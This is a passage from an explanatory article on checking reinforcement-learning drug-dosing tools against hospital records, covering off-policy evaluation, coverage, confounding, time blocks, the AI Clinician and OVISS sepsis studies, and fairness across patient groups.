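where 6 is the top of the disability scale. After the same correction to the deterioration penalty, the lead fell to 0.0025, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.291).

With a sound estimate, the lead should hardly move. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition before treatment, so subtracting its average, $\bar f$, lowers the scores of the policy and the clinicians equally:

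$$(V_{policy}-\bar f)-(V_{clinicians}-\bar f)=V_{policy}-V_{clinicians}$$

If the lead shrinks anyway, the method was probably mistaking the effect of how ill the patients were for an effect of the policy. Rhee's result is less clear because the new reward also dropped a penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which could explain some of the change.

The E-value, a more common safeguard, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee's E-value was about 18, which looks very reassuring, but the measure only covers unrecorded factors, and the stroke registry had recorded severity in detail.

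### Whether anyone similar got the recommended dose

Coverage is the extent to which past patients similar to the current patient received doses close to the recommended dose. Where coverage is poor, the model extrapolates, and its predictions depend mostly on its assumptions.

*Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why records may lack similar patients who received a given treatment. The first is that a medical rule excludes the treatment. Heart failure, for instance, rules out anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, so no amount of data will show how those patients would do on them. The second is that no similar patient happened to get the dose, in which case a larger dataset may fill the gap.

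Since a dose can take any value, the check has to use a range around the recommendation. *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (2026), whose own example comes from finance, measures coverage as the chance that a case with characteristics $Z$ would receive a treatment $T$ between $t_1$ and $t_2$:

$$P(t_1\le T\le t_2\mid Z)=\int_{t_1}^{t_2}f(t\mid Z)\,dt$$

where $f$ is the estimated spread of doses among similar patients. Take the cases where GLUCOSE recommended about 2 units of insulin and clinicians had given 5.9 on average. Suppose, for illustration, that doses for similar patients follow a bell curve around 5.9 with a standard deviation of 2. Then about 3% of them got a dose between 1.5 and 2.5 units. A thousand similar patient-hours would contain only 30 or so that bear on the recommendation.

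With repeated doses, the number of patients whose treatment matches the policy falls much faster. If clinicians and a policy agree on 80% of hourly doses, and agreement in each hour is independent of the other hours, only $0.8^{24}$, or about 0.5%, of patients would have received the policy's treatment for a full day.

A team should set the minimum coverage in advance and apply it within each kind of patient and operation, because good overall coverage can hide a group that has none. Where coverage falls short, *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* suggests trimming those cases from the analysis or reweighting the data. If cases are trimmed, the tool should make no recommendation for such patients, because it never learned from them. A less strict method from Liu and colleagues offers several reasonable treatments with a confidence level and identifies the options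 that were rare in the training data.

### The fentanyl and propofol study

All of these problems appear in the fentanyl and propofol study that Lim published with Junqi Cui and three other colleagues in February 2026. The team used records from a California medical centre to estimate how the total amounts of the two drugs given during surgery affected a patient's chance of going to intensive care within 24 hours.

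The study started with 67,134 procedures and kept 23,658. It excluded anaesthetics shorter than 60 minutes, patients under 18 or over 84, and cases with no preoperative metabolic tests. Healthy people having minor surgery often don't have those tests, so the last exclusion probably removed many low-risk patients. Of the remaining patients, 66.6% went to intensive care, compared with the 15–20% that Lim and colleagues cite as typical of surgical patients. Results from this group may not apply to an ordinary operating list.

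The high rate also raises doubts about the outcome, because surgical teams often book an intensive care bed before the operation. *Incidence of unplanned intensive care unit admission following surgery and associated factors* notes that this decision usually depends on the procedure, the patient's other illnesses, hospital policy and the number of free beds. If the bed was booked in advance, the fentanyl cannot have caused the admission. Lim and colleagues counted any admission within 24 hours and did not separate planned from unplanned admissions.

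Unplanned admissions to intensive care are much rarer. *An analysis of unplanned postoperative admissions to the intensive care units* (Ghafoor, Hammad and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 0.28–2.2% after elective surgery. Even at 2.2%, the 23,658 procedures in the California study would have led to about 520 unplanned admissions, but the study had 15,768 admissions in total. The estimate of 520 is too low because the California patients were sicker and not all their operations were elective, but most of the admissions were probably planned.

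#### Total dose and length of surgery

Lim and colleagues measured each drug as the total given from start to finish, divided by body weight. Suppose a patient weighing 70 kg gets 100 micrograms of fentanyl at the start of surgery and 50 more each hour. The total is 2.1 mcg/kg after a one-hour operation and 5 mcg/kg after a five-hour one. The regimen is the same, but the longer operation is more likely to end in intensive care. Unless the analysis adjusts for the length of the operation, it will wrongly attribute the extra intensive care admissions to fentanyl.

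Lim and colleagues do not list length of surgery among their variables. They adjusted for the category of surgery, which captures part of it, but operations within a category can last one hour or eight. *Intraoperative guidance of anesthesia*, a trial in women having hysterectomies, found that the total fentanyl dose was significantly associated with the length of the operation even within that single procedure. Data on surgery length were available to adjust for it, since *Accurate surgery time prediction (ASTP) strategy based on artificial intelligence techniques* used them from the same database.

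Measuring the dose as the average concentration of fentanyl at its site of action largely avoids the problem. Santa Cruz Mercado, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Intraoperative Opioid Administration With Postoperative Pain and Opioid Use*, estimated this concentration in 61,249 surgical patients. It had almost no correlation with the length of surgery (−0.01). They excluded patients admitted to intensive care, so their results can't show whether fentanyl leads to admission.

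The balance check provides little reassurance here. After adjustment, the average standardised difference was 0.04, below the 0.1 limit, but Lim and colleagues excluded variables that failed that limit, so the average leaves out the worst imbalances. The check also can't detect imbalances in variables the analysis never included.

#### The "optimal" dose

Lim and colleagues name 3.5–4.0 mcg/kg of fentanyl with 1.25–4.25 mg/kg of propofol as the optimal range. Their own results don't fit this:

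| Fentanyl (mcg/kg) | Propofol (mg/kg) | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75–2.0 | 2.1–2.2 | Risk of intensive care below 40% |
| 2.5–3.5 | 2–3 | Risk rises to 60% |
| 3.5–4.0 | 1.25–4.25 | "Optimal" range |
| Over 3 | Over 3.5 | Risk increases by 36% |
| Over 5 | Under 1 | Risk reaches 92% |

Predicted risk is lower at fentanyl doses around 1.75–2.0 mcg/kg, and Lim and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that it climbs sharply above 3.5 mcg/kg. Part of the optimal range, including 3.8 mcg/kg of fentanyl with 4 mg/kg of propofol, lies inside a region where they report a 36% increase in risk.

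The records also contain few doses in the recommended range. The median fentanyl dose was 1.60 mcg/kg in patients who went to intensive care and 1.47 mcg/kg in those who didn't, and the upper quartiles were 2.52 and 2.14 mcg/kg. If the doses follow a log-normal distribution with those quartiles, only about 3% of patients, or roughly 500 of the 16,949 who received both drugs, were given between 3.5 and 4.0 mcg/kg. Each subgroup in the study would have fewer still.

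The paper also describes the 36% figure inconsistently. In the abstract, it is the added risk from high fentanyl with low propofol. In the results, it is the added risk from high doses of both drugs. In the discussion, it is the predicted probability of admission in the high-risk region, but the results give that probability as 92%. The estimate is also oddly close to the lower end of its confidence interval, 35.1% to 50.9%. By contrast, the average effect of giving the two drugs together was an increase of about one percentage point.

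The most dangerous combination in the study, high fentanyl with very little propofol, may also reflect confounding by indication. Propofol lowers blood pressure, so anaesthetists often use less of it and more opioid in patients with weak hearts. Many of these patients go to intensive care regardless of the doses they receive.

Lim and colleagues call the clinical implications exploratory and say the findings need external validation before they can inform decision support. Validation at a second hospital would not be enough, because long operations probably lead to more fentanyl and more intensive care there too, so the same mistake could go undetected. The analysis first needs to adjust for length of surgery and count only unplanned admissions.

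### How fixed time blocks reverse cause and effect

Clinicians adjust insulin and vasopressors repeatedly and at irregular times, but most reinforcement-learning methods are designed for decisions at regular intervals. Researchers therefore usually divide the record into equal blocks of time and average what happened in each. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed had regularised their data in this or a similar way. GLUCOSE uses one-hour blocks, and four-hour blocks are standard in sepsis research, including the AI Clinician.

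Averaging glucose readings over a block of time can hide dangerous ones. If a patient's glucose is 60 mg/dL and then 140 in the same block, the average is a healthy 100. Averaging can also obscure the order of events. If a model uses the average glucose from the same block as the dose, that average includes readings taken after the dose changed. Researchers avoid this by pairing each dose with the glucose from the previous block, but that creates a different error.

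Suppose a patient's glucose averages 150 between 6:00 and 10:00. At 10:20 it jumps to 250, and at 10:34 the nurse raises the insulin. Grouping the records into four-hour blocks pairs the increase in insulin with the earlier average of 150 and treats the 250 reading as if it came after the increase. A model trained on these records learns that the nurse raised the insulin when glucose was normal and that glucose then rose sharply.

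Frost and colleagues looked for such reversals in 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. Staff raised the insulin after a high glucose reading 39,342 times, typically within 14 minutes, and cut or stopped it after a low one 2,049 times, typically within 8 minutes. More than 70% of these pairs of readings and dose changes fell inside a single block, which reversed their apparent order. The share was high even with one-hour blocks and grew with longer ones, because a 14-minute gap that starts at a random moment fits inside a one-hour block 77% of the time and inside a four-hour block 94% of the time.

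To measure the effect on treatment, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients: 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test. A simulated clinician adjusted insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. They then trained three algorithms on the resulting records, once with the real decision times and again after converting the data to 10-minute, 2-hour or 4-hour steps.

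Policies trained on 4-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician under all three algorithms, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original times. Off-policy evaluation on the same blocked data did not reveal this, and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A hospital relying on those predictions could have trialed a tool that performed worse than its own staff.

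The exact percentages may not apply to real wards. The virtual patients had type 1 diabetes, and the timing of decisions was random, whereas real nurses check sooner when they are worried. Frost and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulator tracks few measurements, which may make it unusually sensitive to lost detail. However, the reversals came from real hospital records.

Any team can run the same check on its own data by counting how many dose changes fall in the same block as the reading that prompted them, how many high or low readings are hidden by a normal average, and how many blocks contain two or more dose changes.

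### Keeping the real decision times

Frost and colleagues propose leaving each decision at its real time and giving the algorithm the length of time until the next one. The framework for this is a semi-Markov decision process. If a dose $a$ stays in place for $\Delta$ time steps, its value is

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\Delta-1}\gamma^i p_{i+1}+\gamma^{\Delta}V(s')\right]$$

where $p_{i+1}$ is the reward at each step, $\gamma$ is the discount per step and $V(s')$ is the value of the patient's state at the next decision. With GLUCOSE's discount of 0.67 an hour, whatever follows the next decision counts at 82% if that decision comes after half an hour and at 30% if it comes after three hours.

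In the simulation, the two algorithms that tried to improve on past care beat the simulated clinician when they had the real times, and off-policy evaluation predicted their performance fairly well. Splitting each long-held dose into separate 10-minute decisions worked less well, because the algorithms then produced policies that relied on being able to correct the dose every 10 minutes, which wasn't possible. The evaluation scores were still reasonably accurate.

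Only one of the 50 studies in the review explicitly modelled irregular decision times. It trained a warfarin model on data from 22,502 patients in three large trials. Patients on warfarin may return in a week or in two months, so the model treats each dose change as lasting until the next visit. It estimates the INR between tests by drawing a straight line from one result to the next, and receives a reward of 1 for each day the INR is between 2 and 3. For example, if the INR rises steadily from 1.8 to 3.4 over eight days, the first six days earn the reward.

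The straight line is an assumption, since nobody measured the INR on those days. The researchers limited the guesswork by splitting a patient's history wherever more than 90 days passed between visits, or where a dose or INR was missing or impossible.

They tested the model on 5,730 patients from a fourth trial by comparing medical centres. Each 10% increase in a centre's agreement with the model was associated with a 6.78% improvement in time in range and 11% fewer strokes, other clots and major bleeds. Even with the timing handled properly, the model did only slightly better than a simple rule table that adjusts the dose by a fixed percentage depending on the INR, for which the figures were 6.10% and 10%.

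Centres that agree with the model might also provide better care in general. To check, the researchers looked at patients in the same trial who took dabigatran, a drug that doesn't need INR-guided dose changes. If better general care explained the result, those patients should have had fewer strokes and bleeds at the same centres. They had 4% fewer for each 10% increase in agreement, with an uncertainty range from 10% fewer to 2% more. That difference could be due to chance, but better general care could still account for part of the 11%.

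## Estimating from past records what the tool would do to patients

Once the records have passed those checks, developers can use off-policy evaluation to estimate how patients would have done on the tool's doses. One approach gives extra weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the tool's recommendations. Another fits a model that predicts outcomes on doses the patients didn't get. Doubly robust estimates combine the two. All three assume that the records include everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome.

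### Giving extra weight to patients who match

Statisticians call the weighting approach importance sampling. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the standard formula for the weight of patient $n$:

$$w_n=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the dose the patient got at decision $t$, and $s_t$ is the patient's condition at the time. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose that dose, and the bottom is the probability that clinicians would.

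Many dosing policies recommend exactly one dose for each state, so the numerator is either 1 or 0. A single disagreement makes the product 0 and removes the patient from the estimate. If a patient's treatment matched the policy at all three decisions, and clinicians had a 50% chance of choosing that dose each time, the weight is $1/0.5^3=8$. Only one in eight similar patients would have received that sequence of doses, so this patient represents all eight.

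If $R_n$ is the patient's outcome, the basic estimate and the weighted one are

$$\hat V_{IS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n w_nR_n\qquad\qquad \hat V_{WIS}=\frac{\sum_n w_nR_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

Take five patients, counting survival as 1 and death as 0:

| Patient | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Survived |
| B | 1 | Survived |
| C | 1 | Died |
| D | 0 | Survived |
| E | 0 | Died |

The basic estimate is 9/5, an impossible survival rate of 180%. The weighted estimate is 9/10, or 90%, but it depends almost entirely on patient A. If A had died, the weighted estimate would have been 10%.

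The effective sample size measures this problem:

$$n_{eff}=\frac{\left(\sum w_n\right)^2}{\sum w_n^2}=\frac{(8+1+1+0+0)^2}{8^2+1^2+1^2+0^2+0^2}=\frac{100}{66}\approx1.5$$

These five records contain about as much information as one and a half patients treated according to the policy. Developers should report this number with any off-policy score.

The weights are estimates too, because nobody knows the exact probability that a clinician would have chosen a given dose. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, warns that the result depends critically on how precisely developers estimate these probabilities. If the true probability at each of A's decisions was 40% rather than 50%, A's weight should have been 15.6.

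A per-decision version of importance sampling weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point. If the tool's dose differs from the recorded dose at hour ten, the rewards from the first nine hours still count in the estimate. This helps with insulin, where there can be a reward every hour. It helps much less with a sepsis tool whose only reward is survival, because that reward comes at the end.

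### Predicting outcomes on doses patients didn't get

Fitted Q-evaluation uses every patient, including those whose treatment never matched the policy. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect if a patient in state $s$ gets dose $a$ now and the policy's doses from then on. The software starts with $\hat Q_0=0$ and repeatedly fits a regression to the records:

$$\hat Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_f\sum\Big(f(s,a)-\big[r+\gamma\,\hat Q_k(s',\pi(s'))\big]\Big)^2$$

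where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the patient's next state, $\pi(s')$ is the dose the policy would give there and $\gamma$ is the discount. The first pass learns only the immediate reward, the second looks two steps ahead, and so on. For example, suppose a patient's glucose earns a reward of 0.2 this hour, the current estimate for the next state is −0.1 and the discount is 0.67. The regression then aims for $0.2+0.67\times(-0.1)=0.133$. Once the estimates settle, the policy's score is the average of $\hat Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))$ over the patients' starting states.

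These scores vary less than importance-sampling scores, but the low spread can be misleading where coverage is poor. Gottesman and colleagues got a score that was far too high when they evaluated a sepsis policy with a related method, a model of how patients respond to treatment. Survival scored 100 points and death scored -100, discounted over the stay. Clinicians' actual care, with 21% mortality, scored about 30. A score of 50 would require that no patients died. The model gave the learned policy about 70, which would also require much shorter stays.

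### Correcting the model with the weights

A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction, then uses the patients who did get the policy's dose to correct it. For a single decision, the formula is

$$\hat V_{DR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\Big[\hat Q(s_n,\pi(s_n))+w_n\big(R_n-\hat Q(s_n,a_n)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a model predicts 80% survival on the recommended dose for 200 similar patients. Clinicians gave that dose to a quarter of them, so those 50 patients have a weight of 4 and the others 0. Of the 50, 35 survived. The correction is

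$$\frac{35\times4\times(1-0.8)+15\times4\times(0-0.8)}{200}=\frac{28-48}{200}=-0.1$$

and the estimate falls to 70%, which is the survival rate the 50 patients actually had.

The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its estimate is right if either the outcome model or the weights are right. It can still fail if both are wrong, which is likely when the records leave out a confounder.

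With few matching patients, the correction is also too noisy to cancel the model's errors. In the sepsis study, the doubly robust estimate favored the learned policy over clinicians, but the weighted estimate, which used no outcome model, showed no clear advantage.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician, the sepsis tool that suggests fluid and vasopressor doses, brought these methods to wide attention. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2018 that its policy had a higher estimated value than clinicians' treatment. They also reported that, in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doses matched its recommendations.

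Gottesman and colleagues had shown a few months earlier how both kinds of evidence can mislead. Their group included Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, who also worked on the AI Clinician, and their test used a similar design. They divided the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis into four-hour blocks, sorted patients into 750 states and limited the policy to 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

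Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. The effective sample size from the formula above can't be higher than that, and is usually lower. These 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 blocks, or about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for the whole group. Few patients matched the policy partly because sepsis treatment involves so many decisions. Even a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients from start to finish.

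The weighted estimate then ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the clinicians' own. The only patients who matched that policy had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that a "zero-drug" policy had also scored well in other sepsis research, under the methods researchers were using to justify learned policies.

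Mortality can be lowest among patients whose doses matched a policy's recommendations even when the policy chooses doses at random. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient got and the dose a learned policy recommended. The curve was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses agreed. They then drew the same chart for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both curves were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable. Confounding by indication and the choice of dose levels, most of which were close to zero, made almost any policy appear to agree best with the care of patients who survived.

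The policy itself was also unstable. In a simpler version with 100 patient groups, repeating the grouping from different random starting points and retraining produced policies that chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. A developer can easily repeat both tests by retraining the tool several times to see how often its doses change, and by scoring "never treat" and "random dose" with the method used for the tool. If either of those policies scores well, the method can't support a claim about the tool.

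Later work on the AI Clinician mostly concerned its safety. For example, Festor and colleagues tested penalties for dangerous doses. None of the three human trials in Frost and colleagues' review tested the AI Clinician. Gottesman and colleagues had advised researchers to evaluate policies close to what clinicians already do, and to let a policy offer several reasonable doses, because both leave more patients with a non-zero weight. The next prominent sepsis study addressed a narrower question, which also helps.

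### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually get norepinephrine first. If that doesn't raise their blood pressure enough, clinicians often add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Guidelines don't set a firm threshold for adding it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule. The study, known as OVISS, covers only when to start vasopressin, not what dose to give or how to wean patients off it.

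The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the software used 14 changing measurements and the patient's fixed characteristics to determine whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined hospital death with changes in blood pressure, lactate (a sign of poor circulation), organ failure and norepinephrine dose. The researchers tested the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

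In the external data, the rule would have treated far more patients than clinicians did:

| At the start of vasopressin | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on it | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

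Using weighted importance sampling, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule scored 31 points more than clinicians' care in the validation data (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). They also used logistic regression to compare hours in which care agreed with the rule and hours in which it didn't, weighting patients to adjust for recorded differences. Agreement was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) and of needing a kidney machine (0.47), but not of needing a ventilator (1.00).

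They repeated the evaluation by sex, age (under 65, or 65 and over) and race, and found no significant differences in the recommendations or the results. The race analysis had only three categories: Black, White, and other or unknown. In the California records used to derive the rule, the third category held 45% of patients. It combined Asian, Hispanic and Native American patients with those whose race was not recorded, so the analysis couldn't detect a problem specific to any one of those groups. The same records included 342 Black patients, and real differences are easy to miss in small subgroups.

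### How well the result holds up

On the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the rule scored an estimated 15 points higher than clinicians. The interval ran from −48 to 129, so the rule could be much worse than clinicians or much better.

The external interval is narrower, but few patients can have received vasopressin exactly as the rule recommended. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians also gave it, only 338 started it in the recommended hour. If an analysis kept only patients whose treatment matched the rule throughout their stay, it would keep those 338, or 4% of the 8,884 patients the rule would have treated, plus the patients for whom the rule never recommended vasopressin and clinicians never gave it.

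The mortality result also weakened when Kalimouttou and colleagues changed their settings:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour blocks instead of one-hour | Not significant |
| Equal weight on each part of the reward | Not significant |
| Adjusted for hospital and unit, Pittsburgh patients only | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |

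A non-significant result doesn't show that the rule has no effect. Frost and colleagues found that longer blocks can make a policy worse, so the two-hour result may partly reflect a worse rule. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 also reduces the weight of a reward 24 hours away from 79% of its value to 29%, so the software is solving a different problem. Still, no clinical evidence favours one of these settings over the others, and a hospital would be relying on the one combination that gave the strongest result.

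*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, reports that the reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a drop in norepinephrine dose (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026). The guide warns that small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. Before discounting, 21 hours with a falling norepinephrine dose would outweigh it.

Vasopressin is especially likely to earn those points because it reduces the need for norepinephrine whether or not the patient survives. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes two large trials that confirmed this effect but found no overall reduction in mortality. In OVISS, the rule's biggest lead over clinicians was on the norepinephrine part of the reward. Murray and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis with a penalty for death so large that the smaller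 rewards can't exceed it.

The software could also recommend only one treatment. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could only decide whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it recommended the tube far more often than clinicians did. The policy had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only care it could recommend. When they added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared. The same limitation may partly explain why the OVISS rule would treat 87% of patients.

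Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their rule with simpler ones, and treatment that agreed with the simple rules was associated with worse survival than usual care. But those rules started vasopressin very late, for example once the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Murray and colleagues consider them clinically irrelevant and propose 0.25 as a fairer threshold. The learned rule may therefore have outperformed them only because it started vasopressin earlier.

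### What an E-value of 1.46 means

Rhee's stroke study had an E-value of about 18. For the OVISS mortality result, Kalimouttou and colleagues report 1.46, so a much weaker unrecorded factor could explain it away. Suppose such a factor is $c$ times as common in one treatment group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of death by $d$. The most it can distort a risk ratio is

$$\frac{c\,d}{c+d-1}$$

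Setting $c$ and $d$ to the same value $E$ and requiring the distortion to equal the whole observed risk ratio $RR$ gives

$$\frac{E^2}{2E-1}=RR\quad\Rightarrow\quad E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

The formula needs a risk ratio above 1, and OVISS reports an odds ratio of 0.81. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, and between 28% and 43% of the external patients died. The standard approximation is to take the square root, so the risk ratio is about $\sqrt{0.81}=0.90$. Turned over, that is $1/0.90=1.11$, and

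$$E=1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times0.11}\approx1.46$$

The same calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1 shows what it would take to make the result non-significant. The risk ratio is $\sqrt{0.91}=0.954$, which turned over is 1.048, and

$$E=1.048+\sqrt{1.048\times0.048}\approx1.27$$

So a factor could be enough if it were only 1.27 times as common among patients treated as the rule advised and linked to survival just as strongly. The models left out two good candidates, the source of the infection and how soon surgeons drained it or removed infected tissue, and Murray and colleagues add early antibiotics as a third. A team that gives antibiotics quickly is probably quick to start vasopressin too. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may reflect closer attention to the patient.

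They also ran two falsification tests, which look for an association where none should exist. The first checked whether agreement with the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one, and it didn't (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This result is some evidence against a fault in the statistical method, but it is a weak test for confounding, because a patient who gets better care is less likely to die in both odd and even hours.

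The second test, which is a better defence, replaced the learned rule with one that started vasopressin two hours after shock began, whatever the patient's condition. If attentive teams starting vasopressin early fully explained the result, agreement with this crude rule should also have been associated with lower mortality, but the odds ratio was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Something about the learned rule's timing seems to matter, though agreement with it could still identify patients who would have done well anyway.

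### A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin

Many doctors could easily take a simpler message from OVISS, that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS shows this but doesn't show reinforcement learning making better decisions than clinicians.

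Other observational studies seemed to agree with OVISS, but at least one of them was not independent support. *Timing of Vasopressin Initiation and In-Hospital Mortality in Norepinephrine-Defined Shock* compared patients who started vasopressin within six hours of shock with those who started later that day. The odds ratios for death were 0.69 and 0.81 in two large databases. OVISS had used both databases for its external tests, so any confounders missing from the records would probably bias both analyses in the same way.

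*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reports on 155 patients in a unit whose protocol was to wait to give vasopressin until norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Mortality was 30.6% when clinicians followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't. The protocol would often delay treatment that the OVISS rule would start, yet following it was also associated with better survival. As with the U-shaped curves, agreement with quite different rules can look beneficial. The study is small, and de Nadal warns against interpreting the association as causal.

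The randomised evidence came in October 2026. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, VASSPR, which ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each month, a hospital switched between starting vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and starting it at 0.4. Clinicians could depart from the strategy for an individual patient. According to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026), the trial enrolled 3,959 adults and found no significant difference between the groups in survival or other measures of recovery over 28 days. The early group had slightly more cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, and the OVISS reward had no term for side effects like this.

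The trial was probably large enough to detect a benefit of the size OVISS suggests. If 33% of patients die, as the trial's planners assumed, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower mortality to about 28.5%, a drop of 4.5 percentage points. Peltan and colleagues had planned for 2,050 patients and an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5.4 points. With nearly twice as many patients, the trial should have had a similar chance of detecting a drop of roughly 4 points.

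VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule, which also takes account of lactate, organ failure and time since shock began. If the rule identifies the right patients for early vasopressin, it could still help, even if starting early makes no difference on average. VASST, an earlier trial of 778 patients, found no overall survival benefit but gives a hint of this. Among its less severely ill patients, 26.5% of those given vasopressin died within 28 days, against 35.7% of those given norepinephrine alone. But Kalimouttou and colleagues note that the test for a difference between the severity groups gave a p-value of 0.10, which is weak evidence. After VASSPR, the case for the OVISS rule depends on how well it selects patients, and the OVISS results don't show whether its apparent benefit comes from that selection or from confounding.

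### Rejecting a policy or starting a trial

Off-policy evaluation can give a team good reason to reject a policy. If the policy can't beat a simple rule, or its advantage disappears when developers change a setting that has no clinical meaning, the team should reject it. The policy may still be good, but there is too little reason to expose patients to it. If instead the effective sample size is tiny, the records are too limited to evaluate the policy, and the team needs more data or a policy closer to current practice.

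A good result can justify only a trial. Murray and colleagues call off-policy evaluation necessary for generating hypotheses but no substitute for prospective testing, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say the OVISS rule needs randomised trials before bedside use. Usual care varies so much that the rule could beat it in a trial just by making treatment more consistent, so the comparison group should follow a fixed threshold, such as 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. If the learned rule does no better, a hospital can use the threshold without the software.

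## Checking doses across patient groups

Off-policy scores and trial results are usually averages over all patients, so a dosing tool can do well on both while regularly recommending the wrong dose for one group. To detect this, a team has to break the results down by subgroup, a set of patients who share a feature such as age, sex, ancestry or kidney function. This takes data from more patients than most teams have, and the team must also decide what a fair dose is.

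### What makes a dose fair

A dosing tool should not aim to give every patient group the same dose when their needs differ. A variant of the VKORC1 gene makes people more sensitive to warfarin, and people with two copies need roughly half the dose of those with none. According to *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, the variant occurs in 90% of Asians, 37% of Europeans and 14% of Africans. A tool that gave all three groups the same average dose would overdose many Asian patients, underdose many African patients, or both.

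*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) shows how equalising decision rates can harm people in every group. Its main example is lung cancer screening, which doctors recommend to people with a risk of at least 2%. In the paper's data, 74% of Black people met that threshold, compared with 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian people. Screening 62% of every group would mean screening Hispanic and Asian people with a risk of only 1.2%, for whom screening would probably do more harm than good. It would also leave out Black people with a risk between 2% and 2.6%, who would probably benefit.

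A better test of fairness is how well the doses suit the patients who receive them. At a minimum, a tool should leave no group worse off than under the care it replaces. A team should also try to narrow differences in benefit, but not by making the tool worse for the group that benefits most. Suppose a tool raises time in range, the share of time a blood measure stays within its target limits, by 10 percentage points in one group and 4 in another. Reducing the first group's gain to 4 points would make the gains equal without helping either group.

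### Measuring dose errors in each group

Average absolute error can hide opposite mistakes. In this invented example, ten patients all need 5 mg of a drug a day:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended doses (mg) | 5.5, 5.5, 6, 6, 7 | 4.5, 4.5, 4, 4, 3 | |
| Average absolute error (mg) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average signed error (mg) | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| More than 20% too high | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
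| More than 20% too low | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 10 |

The tool's absolute error is the same for both groups, but its signed error shows that it overdoses everyone in group A and underdoses everyone in group B. The signed error comes to zero over all ten patients, so the team has to calculate it separately for each group.

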